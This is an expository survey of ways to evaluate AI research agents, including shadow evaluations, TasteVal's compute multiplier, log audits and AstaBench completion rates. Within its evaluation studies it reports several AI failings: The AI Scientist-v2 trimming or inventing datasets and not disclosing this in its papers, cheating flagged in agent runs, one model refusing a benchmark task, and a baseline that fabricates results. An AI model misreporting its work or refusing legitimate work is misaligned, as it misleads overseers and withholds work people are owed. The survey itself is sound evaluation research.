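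The medical evidence applies only indirectly to research benchmarks. An OSCE candidate carries out the whole task at a station, and the checklist only affects how the examiner scores it. A stage test splits up the task itself, so the candidate has few chances to make a bad decision between steps. If checklists can miss incompetence even when an examiner watches the whole procedure, stage tests can probably miss more.

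### The AI Scientist at a workshop

An early demonstration of whole-cycle testing used The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers. The system proposes ideas in machine learning, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the code for experiments, and then writes a paper from its notes and plots (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*).

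In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two scored below it. The team withdrew the successful paper after review, as it had arranged in advance.

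The paper tested a change to neural network training that was meant to help networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. It reported that the change didn't help, which suited the workshop's focus on negative results in deep learning.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. If three submissions each have an independent 70% chance, at least one will get in with probability

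$$1 - 0.3^3 \approx 0.97$$

so one success in three doesn't suggest that the system is better than the workshop's ordinary authors. It does show that a system could produce a complete paper that reviewers considered good enough for that workshop, which was new. Yamada and colleagues judged for themselves that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

Passing review also didn't establish that the work was sound. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the earlier account of the experiment, reports that the team examined the code and found about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. A network can do well on such a test by memorizing examples. One of the reviewed paper's figures also contradicted its text.

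The humans' role matters most for the argument about decisions. The system generated about 40 ideas in two batches, and people chose three. It then ran each idea several times, and people chose the best manuscript from each set. Nobody edited the code, results or text. Yamada and colleagues are right that the filtering only saved money, because the system would have produced the same papers anyway, along with others. But a researcher also has to recognise which of 40 ideas deserves more work and which draft is fit to submit. *The AI Scientist-v2* compares the selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review. The paper's stated aim was to find out whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

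The result is therefore good evidence about the work done within a run, but much weaker evidence about the choices made around it. More generally, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that some "end-to-end" tests start with a code template and others with a question or a dataset. Readers need to know what each system was given before comparing scores.

### Shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) presents a more demanding test, called a shadow evaluation. An AI agent (a system that can use software tools and act without step-by-step instructions) works on the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the result. Because the paper isn't public, the agent can't look up the findings or recall them from its training data. The graders have spent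 months on the same question, so they are less likely to miss a serious flaw than conference reviewers, whose verdicts are known to be inconsistent.

The team used two papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. The "Personas" question was whether researchers can break down a language model's persona (its stable patterns of behaviour) into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The "TabPFN" question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm for when such a model became less accurate on new data, without access to the right answers for that data. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped decide how much computing power an agent would need.

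Both main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, which works with models from different companies. OpenClaw is a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, a separate allowance for running experiments, a virtual computer and access to the web. It could pass work to subagents, one of which saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a conference referee would. The team also told the agents to use three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened to fix an OpenClaw bug, extend the original five-day deadline by 24 hours, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

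The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

In the Personas run, the agent picked five traits, such as cheerful and cautious, without a principled reason. It trained models on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. The reviewer called this measure "potentially circular". In the TabPFN run, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent instead recommended an alarm that, as far as Nguyen could tell, copied existing methods.

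The engineering went much better. The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, got reviews through the web and email, and compiled complete papers, all without help. Apart from the OpenClaw bug, they dealt with every technical obstacle. This surprised the team's collaborators. Before the runs, nine of the eleven who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

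The literature reviews also impressed the graders, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. These agents would probably have scored well on separate tests of reading, hypothesis generation and coding.

### Where the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs: poor judgement of what counts as publishable research, lack of creative problem solving, failure to backtrack from dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions.

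The agents' poor judgement showed mostly in their choice of evidence. They proposed ambitious hypotheses and then rejected them after tests on small datasets, many of which were synthetic or hand-picked. They presented these negative findings as if they were substantial. Their reviewing subagents mostly returned a "weak reject", which is too generous for papers that the experts rejected outright.

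After the early experiments failed, the agents usually added caveats or made a smaller claim, when they needed to redesign a weak experiment, find a stronger test of the same idea or frame the question differently. David Africa, a co-author of Personas, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." The team disagreed about whether to call this a lack of creativity or something else, such as sticking to an early belief.

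The agents did backtrack on details, by rerunning experiments and adding checks, but they never restarted the project. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and discarded them all in the first 14 hours. It spent the remaining 100-plus hours on a paper arguing that what it had been asked to build was impossible. The task may have encouraged this by requiring a paper and giving no option to abstain, and knowing when to stop is partly a separate skill.

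Neither agent used half of its model credits, although both could check their spending at any time. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. The agents also lost track of explicit rules. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, and the conference could have rejected them without review for that alone.

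Some of these failures support the argument for whole-cycle tests more than others. Abandoning an approach, dividing up a budget and judging whether a problem is solved are all decisions between stages, but forgetting a page limit is a weakness in any long task. Some of the graders' most serious criticisms concerned work within a single stage. A good test of experimental design might well have revealed the circular measure without six days of computing.

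The agents' reviews of their own work are stronger evidence for the whole-cycle view. The reviewing subagent found many of the same flaws as the human graders and, like the grader, described the Personas traits as "hand-picked". It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, yet the agents didn't reconsider their basic approach. They gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. So the model could criticise a finished paper when that was its task, but it didn't use the criticism well when running the project. DISCERN found something similar on a smaller scale, in models that recognised a problem without fully adjusting their conclusions.

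As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, this evidence doesn't show whether the subagent can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, and it might have rejected any paper, so the test would need to include good papers too.

The length of the task doesn't seem to explain the failures by itself. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, the older Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app using a similar setup. The team also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to support a stronger conclusion. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the experiments went against them.

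### A second model and scaffold

OpenClaw may have hurt the model's performance, so the team repeated the TabPFN project under the same time and money limits with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped early, the software had another copy of the model review the paper and then made the agent continue.

Most of the failures recurred. The experiments were again too small to support firm conclusions, and the paper had badly formatted figures and made no new contribution. The agent also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way from before, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its best candidate or writing the paper. It did improve on the earlier runs by finding data that had really changed over time or place, rather than changing the data artificially.

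This makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, but it was one run on one of the two questions, and the team spent less effort adapting Codex. In two pilot runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning turned off, the literature reviews and the writing were worse. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The marks are for systems from mid-2026 and may already be out of date, since newer models such as GPT-6 Astra have appeared.

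### What two projects can support

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They tested only two papers, both at the level of top conferences, and the results may not apply to more routine research. The graders knew that the papers came from AI and had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could bias their grading. The Personas reviewer, for example, complained in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of the original, which the agent had never seen. Some of the graders are also coauthors of the study, and members of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent.

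These biases could plausibly move a mark by a point or so, but they are unlikely to explain the rejections, because the most serious objections don't depend on anyone's preferred approach. For example, it is a mistake to conclude that no signal can work after testing only a handful. The team has published the reviews, logs and other materials from the runs, so other experts can check some of these judgements.

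The lack of a human comparison is a bigger gap. The original papers took months of work, and nobody gave another researcher the same question and six days to answer it. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused, and that the graders objected to the quality of the experiments rather than the number. This is a good reason to doubt that more time would have helped the agents, but it doesn't show that a competent human would have received a better mark under the same conditions.

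The study also doesn't test the choice of research question, one of the most important decisions, because the original authors supplied the questions. It tests the cycle only from the hypothesis onwards, so an agent that passed might still be bad at finding questions worth asking.

Kirgis and colleagues describe shadow evaluations as a complement to automatically scored tasks and blind peer review. Expert graders need days to examine one paper properly, so the team could study only two. Two papers were enough to find failures that separate tests of coding and reading would probably have missed, but far too few to estimate how often agents fail in these ways.

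## The case for scoring parts inside a running project

*Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that when a system chooses its own research question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. A rejection therefore doesn't show which skill the system lacked. Tests of individual stages can measure ideas and execution separately, but they leave out most of the decisions made between stages.

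Some AI researchers therefore let the project run and measure particular skills within it. They have tried two methods, which could also be used to test how well the ecologist designs studies. One is to give several ecologists the same question and the same assistant, who does the fieldwork and statistics exactly as told, and see who gets a good answer soonest. The other is to let her work as usual and read her notebook afterwards.

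### The same question and the same programmer

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They test only the last two, and give every candidate the same assistant.

The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether its instructions come from a person or a model. The Coder isn't allowed to fill in important gaps or suggest what to try next, and two monitoring models check the messages in each direction for violations. If a description is too vague, the Researcher has to rewrite it. These rules are meant to stop a weak Researcher from getting credit for the Coder's ideas.

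The eight tasks are all in AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that they don't leak into training data, but they have published one they didn't use. In that task, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and has to select 500 million. A small language model trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well it predicts unseen, good-quality text. All nine languages count equally, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher has to find out by experiment what to filter and how often to repeat the scarce text.

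Each run has 40 hours of computing on an H100, a processor made for AI work, and at most 120 hours in total. The Researcher sees its score on one set of data, but its final score comes from a hidden set.

For comparison, the team recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. The experts had the same Coder and limits, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The team paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The best attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

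### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is how much less computing time a model needs than the expert to get equally far:

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here $s$ is the final score of whichever run ended lower. $C(s)$ is the number of hours the better run took to first reach that score, or the whole budget for the worse run. If the expert finishes on some score after 40 hours and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2x. If instead the model needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25x.

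Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, running each model six times on each task and combining the results with geometric means. A simple ratio between model and expert can't distinguish among models that are far above or below the expert, so they compare each model with a reference from about the same period (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0) and convert the result. They also report a performance multiplier, which ignores computing time and compares only final scores. It is 0 for a deliberately naive solution and 1 for the expert's.

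| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31 to 1.09) | 0.92 |
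| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers differ greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes its result. Each model's average run is compared with the best human attempt, which makes this a demanding comparison for the models. Opus 5.5 cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

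The two measures have grown at very different rates since December 2025. Among leading models, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until then and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The final score relative to the expert has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

These trends are compatible, because progress usually slows during a run. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model whose scores are about 5% higher throughout would reach 1.00 at around hour 20, which gives it a multiplier of about 2. So a multiplier of 2.3x means that Opus 5.5 reaches the expert's result faster, not that its results are 2.3 times as good. A laboratory short of processors would care a lot about the speed. The final score, where the lead is 14%, seems more relevant for judging whether a system can reach sound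 and worthwhile findings.

### What the testers still decide

TasteVal leaves many more decisions to the system than a stage test does. The Researcher chooses each experiment based on the last one, and can abandon an idea and try another. But it doesn't choose the problem or the measure of success, and the rules require it to keep going until the budget runs out.

Deciding how to measure progress is an important research skill, and the standard tasks hardly test it. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how the testers calculated it. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had used the ordinary version. Both models built their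 own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which often predicted the real score badly.

The tasks also don't require much originality. The team used a language model to classify 540 final submissions by how much they added to published methods. None had a component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' submissions had none either, so this isn't a weakness specific to the models. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a known component. A system can therefore beat good researchers on TasteVal by choosing and combining known methods well. That is useful evidence of experimental skill, which is only part of research ability.

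### Whether the fixed partner changes the task

One objection to this design is that research doesn't divide neatly into thinking and coding. An ecologist who cleans her own data might notice that the early trees all stand on the same few built-up streets, but she couldn't notice this if an assistant sent her only a table of averages. She would also have to put every idea into instructions the assistant can follow, which is a separate skill.

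Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks. Its multiplier was 0.80 working alone and 0.84 with the Coder. The ratio of the second to the first was 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so there was no sign of a large effect, though a moderate one is possible. However, when working alone, Opus did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to pursue chance improvements in the visible score.

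This check covers only a model working with a copy of itself, and the human experts may have found the arrangement harder. In the best human runs, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 proposals, compared with about 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and most of the rejections of human proposals were for leaving out details. The experts got better at including details during their runs, which suggests they were learning the format. Rejected proposals didn't use up computing time, so the effect on the experts' scores may be small, but it's hard to be sure because nobody had them repeat the tasks with their own code.

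Fixing the Coder also leaves some irrelevant influences on the score, such as reasoning effort. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 at low effort and 1.29 at maximum effort, so the multiplier describes a model with particular settings rather than the model alone.

### What the logs reveal

The other method lets the system do everything and scores the record of its work. An AI system's logs can include each command and result and many of its notes, far more than most human researchers write down. If the ecologist published only her first result, her paper might look sound, but her notebook would show that the gap shrank when she added temperatures.

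In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (September 2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured how much difference such records make. They had two systems that write whole papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, develop a method for sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The team invented the task so that the answer couldn't be in the systems' training data. In some runs they flipped 20% of the labels in the test data, so even a perfect method should have scored only about 80%. The AI Scientist-v2 twice reported 100%. The team found that it often cut down the supplied dataset or made up its own, and its papers didn't always mention this.

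Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find four kinds of flaw: badly chosen benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misleading metrics, and reporting only the results that looked best on the test data. For each flaw they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it.

| Auditor's performance | With the paper alone | With the paper, logs and code |
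|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects it flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects it flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Access to more than the paper helped most with leaked test data, where correct verdicts rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. This is strong evidence that serious faults can go undetected in a finished paper, at least by this auditor. A human expert or a newer model might detect more of them from the paper alone.

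The auditor with full access still raised many false alarms. Half of the projects in the study had the flaw in question. If only one in ten did, the auditor would correctly flag about 78 out of 1,000 projects and wrongly flag 270, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. The team also inserted some of the flaws by hand, because leaked data and misused metrics were rare in the systems' own work. For leaks, it changed the logs to match. Flaws that arise naturally may be harder to find.

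### Five questions about a research run

Logs can also show how well an investigation developed. Zhong, Wu and colleagues built DFM-Bench to evaluate DiscoveryRSI, a system that develops hypotheses and learns from its earlier attempts (*DiscoveryRSI*, October 2026). The benchmark has five questions about a run, from the merit of a single hypothesis to the use of the whole budget. Language models grade the answers against rubrics (lists of criteria). The table shows the system's results on battery research.

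| Question | What the graders examine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hypothesis worthwhile and testable? | The proposal, its study plan and its evidence | 5.61 out of 10 |
| What did a revision add? | A hypothesis and the version before it | Substantive progress in 58% of 366 revisions |
| Does a line of work build up useful evidence? | A chain of successive hypotheses | 81.5 out of 100 |
| Does the whole run explore well and spend its effort well? | All the lines of work, with the decisions and budget | 71.3 out of 100 |
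| What did the work contribute? | Groups of related proposals | 20 contributions, 7 of them with diagnostic or research evidence |

In the tree project, adding the temperature records would count as a substantive revision. The choice between shading lamps and studying leaf fall next spring concerns the whole run. The graders judge the run directly and don't average the scores of its lines of work, because several good lines can still be a poor use of the time overall.

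Separate scores help show what has improved. In the life sciences, two rounds of training raised the average quality of the system's hypotheses from 4.86 to 5.39. The score for falsifiability (whether evidence could count against the hypothesis) rose from 4.00 to 6.20, but importance fell from 6.48 to 6.04 and novelty from 4.87 to 4.58. The overall score still rose because it is a weighted average. Anyone who cared mainly about how important and novel the questions were would say the system had got slightly worse. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are conventions.

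The team also acknowledges that the three reviews of each hypothesis come from the same family of models with different instructions, so they may share blind spots. It has yet to calibrate these graders against independent human experts. In a separate exercise, 27 people with medical or biological training rated 292 proposals without seeing the automatic grades. They rated 41% of DiscoveryRSI's revisions as improvements and 12% as worse than the originals, compared with 31% and 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the revisions were often real improvements, but it doesn't show that the automatic graders can identify them.

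DFM-Bench can score a completed investigation, but DiscoveryRSI so far produces only hypotheses and study plans ready for a computer to run. Most of these results therefore concern how well the system planned its research, and a good plan may still not lead to a discovery.

### Sound but unusual routes

Anyone who grades a process needs some idea of what a good one looks like, and may mark down a researcher who reaches a sound finding another way. Checklists in medical exams carry the same risk.

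The risk is clearest when a test uses human papers as the model. *ARAC* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) describes ARAC-Bench, which scores how closely systems reproduce the research behind 200 conference papers. A literature search earns marks for finding the works the original paper cited, although a different approach to the same problem might need different reading. Code earns nothing for a missing standard module, and settings such as the learning rate earn marks for matching the paper's, even if other values would work. Some of this is fair, because the coding stage asks systems to rebuild the paper's method. But rewarding similarity to the paper makes the score a poor guide to whether a system could find a better method.

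Cui and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.81 between their rankings of ten systems and the rankings ten doctoral candidates gave. However, they had asked the candidates to rank the systems partly by how closely they followed human research behaviour. The agreement therefore suggests that the benchmark measures likeness to human research fairly well, but it can't show that the benchmark scores unusual but sound work fairly.

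*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) avoids a model answer altogether. It looks for situations in the log that call for a response and counts how often the system responded:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{opportunities taken}}{\text{opportunities offered}}$$

Each experiment is an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion. Evidence that contradicts an idea is an opportunity to repair the idea or explain why it failed. A written claim counts as supported only if something the system ran supports it. Shi and colleagues use such counts to score how well a system handles evidence, experiments and revisions, and they check separately for cheating. They also describe six habits without ranking them, such as whether the system states a hypothesis before experimenting or runs the experiment first. Leaving the habits unranked is a good answer to much of the objection,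 because a system can work in an unusual order without losing marks.

The method can catch mistakes that a final score would miss. The evidence comes from 119 existing runs on three benchmarks, two of which logged the true result of each experiment. On those two, only 16% and 29% of the experiments that agents read as improvements had beaten the run's best result so far. The method's check for cheating agreed fairly well with outside auditors. It flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which they had found cheating. It also flagged about a dozen others, but it looks for more kinds of rule-breaking than they did.

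But the method penalises systems that don't write down their reasoning. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 for its experiments, while the GPT, Kimi and GLM models scored between 0.42 and 0.51. Shi and colleagues explain that a model scores low here when its record omits its reasoning, because the method can't distinguish unwritten reasoning from none. An ecologist who thought of temperature on the way home and never wrote down why would also score low.

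Runs with good process scores should also produce good results, but there is little evidence of this so far. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. That finding comes from counting actions, not from the scores for handling evidence, so a system might still score well on handling evidence and discover little.

### TasteVal and the rejected papers

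In TasteVal, a model beat human experts at experimental research, while in the shadow evaluations the original authors rejected both papers outright. The studies tested different models on different kinds of task, so these results need not conflict.

The models in the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both had compute multipliers below the expert baseline on TasteVal, and Opus 5.5 came later. This can't fully explain the quality of the papers, because Opus 4.8's final scores on TasteVal were about level with the experts', at 1.01. If the tasks in the two evaluations had been equally hard in the same ways, we would have expected better papers.

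The openness of the task probably matters more. A TasteVal Researcher gets a dataset and a score to improve, and can see after each experiment whether it is making progress. As Kirgis and colleagues argue, an agent can't work by improving a known metric when it first has to decide what evidence would settle the question. TasteVal's fixed test data would have exposed weak experiments like those in the rejected papers straight away, and its rules forbid a Researcher to stop with budget left. The drop in scores when TasteVal withheld its metric also suggests that openness matters, although the drop was too uncertain to be conclusive.

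So current models may be very good at experimenting towards a goal someone else has defined, and much worse at defining one. Testers would have to run a shadow evaluation on Opus 5.5 to see how much of the difference is due to newer models. They would need a new unpublished paper, because one of the original two is now public.

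## Whether success at each stage adds up to a finished project

Even good measurements of every part of a project don't show how often a system would finish one. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of them necessary, and a system gets each step right 70% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, like tosses of a weighted coin, the chance of getting all ten right is

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

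or about one project in 35.

But the steps may not be independent. Ten such projects might have 30 failures among their 100 steps. If all 30 failures are in the same three projects, the other seven projects are complete. If each project has three failures, none is complete. The item pass rate (the average share of required steps that a system gets right) is 70% in both cases, but the completion rate (the share of projects in which every required step is right) is 70% in the first case and 0% in the second.

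For steps with success rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the limits are

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\right) \;\le\; P(\text{all steps right}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

The upper limit is the success rate of the weakest step, since a system can't complete more projects than it gets through that step. For ten equally reliable steps, the range is very wide until the steps are almost perfect:

| Success rate per step | Lowest possible completion rate | Completion rate if independent | Highest possible completion rate |
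|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 3% | 70% |
| 82% | 0% | 14% | 82% |
| 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |

The pass rate on separate tasks doesn't determine how often whole projects are completed. To calculate that rate, a tester also has to know how the failures cluster, and can learn this only by running whole projects.

### What AstaBench's end-to-end tasks specify

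Two of the eleven benchmarks in Ai2's AstaBench consist of whole AI research projects. Each has 40 test tasks, and one is harder than the other. The system has to produce a report, the code and any other files that support its results.

The tasks leave much less open than the name "end-to-end" suggests. One published example concerns a model that labels the emotion in each line of a conversation, using links to some of the earlier lines. The task description gives the hypothesis that extra links between lines with similar content will improve the labels, along with the dataset, the accuracy measures and the two baselines. For the pilot experiment, it even sets how similar two lines must be to be linked (0.8) and the maximum number of links added per line (three). An example from the harder set specifies four conditions to compare, how to split the data and which statistical tests to run.

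In the tree project, this is like giving the ecologist her hypothesis, the tree register, the temperature records and a list of analyses. She would still have plenty to do, and could fail. But Ai2 acknowledges that the tasks only weakly test coming up with ideas and planning, so the results mainly show whether a system can carry out a detailed plan.

Each task has its own rubric, typically with 10 to 15 required items, such as implementing a baseline or repeating the experiment. A language model checks each item against the report, the code and the other files. It gives credit only if at least one of these shows that the system did the work and none contradicts it.

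### Seventy percent of the steps, almost none of the projects

In October 2025, Ai2 published item pass rates for many systems and completion rates for three:

| System and model | Items met, standard set | Projects complete, standard set | Items met, harder set | Projects complete, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Panda (Claude Sonnet 4) | 70.5% | 0 of 40 | 68.2% | 1 of 40 |
| Asta CodeScientist (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 65.3% | 2 of 40 | 64.5% | 1 of 40 |
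| Faker (GPT-4.1) | 39.2% | 0 of 40 | 25.4% | 0 of 40 |

Ai2 explains the gap with the same arithmetic, in which a project of ten steps, each with a 70% chance of success, has about a 3% chance of being completed. The results are close to that prediction, but 40 projects are too few to show that the failures were independent. One completion in 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 13%. With so few projects, chance may also explain why Panda completed fewer than CodeScientist despite meeting more items on the standard set.

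Faker tests the scoring by inventing a report, code and results that look like successful research, without running any experiments. It still met a quarter of the items on the harder set and nearly two fifths on the standard set, so an item pass rate of 40% may mean very little. Its completion rate was zero, which is a point in favour of that measure.

Completion rates are more sensitive to grading errors, however, because one wrong verdict can change the result for the whole project. A person checked 50 of the judge's verdicts and found 92% of them correct. If the judge wrongly failed 8% of the items that a system had met, a perfect project with 12 items would count as complete only $0.92^{12} \approx 37\%$ of the time. But most of the mistakes Ai2 describes were in the systems' favor, so the true completion rates may be lower than the published ones.

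### Qiushi Engine a year later

By September 2026, the scores had risen a lot. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that their research system, using a preview version of the DeepSeek V4 Pro model, met 416 of the 507 required items (82.1%) on the 40 harder tasks and completed four projects (10%).

The projects had 12.7 items on average, so independence predicts a completion rate of

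$$0.821^{12.7} \approx 0.08$$

or about three projects in 40. Doing the calculation separately for each project, since some have 8 items and others 17, raises the prediction to 3.5. The actual result was therefore very close to what independence predicts, although four completions in 40 are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 24%.

The spread of the projects' scores is another way to check whether failures clustered in a few projects. If failures were scattered at random, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 10.9 percentage points, and clustering would make it larger. The actual standard deviation was 11.9, so there was probably little clustering overall.

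Some failures did cluster. One project required Qiushi to use GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 to extract medication details from clinical text. It couldn't get access to either model, and failed six of the 13 items: two on using the models, and four on repeated runs, statistical tests, a combined analysis and a comparison of model sizes. In eight other projects, Qiushi failed only one item each. If it had passed those eight items, its item pass rate would have risen only from 82.1% to 83.6%, but its completion rate would have tripled to 30%.

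The most common gap was in repeated runs and statistics, where Qiushi fell short in 16 of the 40 projects. This alone meant it could complete at most 60% of them. Li and colleagues suggest that systems leave this work until last and then run short of steps. Using more computing didn't seem to help, as the correlation between a project's score and the amount of text the model processed was almost zero.

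The comparison with 2025 is rough. Asta Panda's score on the harder set was 68.2% in Ai2's paper but 56.5% on the public leaderboard in September 2026, probably because the judge had changed. If so, comparing the published scores understates the improvement since 2025. Qiushi also used its own tools rather than AstaBench's standard ones, so its lead over other systems isn't entirely due to better research skills.

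A complete project isn't necessarily a good one either. In one of the four, also on emotions in conversation, Qiushi met all 12 items because it ran the required tests and reported the results honestly, even though its main model's accuracy ranged from 0 to 0.066, where 1 is perfect. In a project on hidden triggers in language models, Qiushi reported a legitimate negative result but missed completion by one item because it hadn't varied the share of corrupted training data. Li and colleagues say the score measures whether the system did the specified work, not whether the findings are new or interesting.

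### A pipeline for studying how flies walk

AstaBench doesn't show whether the systems could have done the failed steps if given them separately. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues tested this directly in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (June 2026). They gave agents the same work both as separate stages and as one long project.

The work comes from optogenetics, in which scientists use light to switch particular nerve cells on or off. The raw material is video of fruit flies. The final question is whether switching certain cells changes how long a fly keeps each foot on the ground while walking, in ten genetically modified strains compared with a control group. Answering it takes seven stages of software, and the harder ones can take an expert months to build. On average, the code for one stage is about ten times as long as the code for a task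 in ScienceAgentBench, a similar earlier benchmark.

Horstmann and colleagues compared each agent's software with the scientists' own. They measured both against hand-made labels where the data had them, and otherwise measured how far the agent's output differed from the scientists'. A score of 1.0 is the passing level. A full pass also requires meeting the standard on nearly every test video or strain, so an agent can average more than 1.0 and still fail.

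The table shows average scores over three trials for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced both. In the whole-project trials shown here, the agents received the instructions for all seven stages at once.

| Stage | What the software does | Claude Code, stage alone | Claude Code, whole project | Codex, stage alone | Codex, whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
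| Body tracking | Follows each fly through the video | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Registration | Puts the tracks on a common scale | 1.93 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Keypoint tracking | Locates 21 points on each fly | 1.38 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.25 |
| Feature computation | Calculates measures of behaviour | 1.86 | 1.62* | 1.86 | 1.55* |
| Walking classification | Decides when a fly is walking | 2.28 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
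| Gait segmentation | Decides when each foot is on the ground | 0.45 | 0.25* | 0.93 | 0.30* |
| Statistical comparison | Tests each strain against the control group | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

\* Graded after the testers had supplied correct body tracking, because these stages can't otherwise be compared with the scientists' version.

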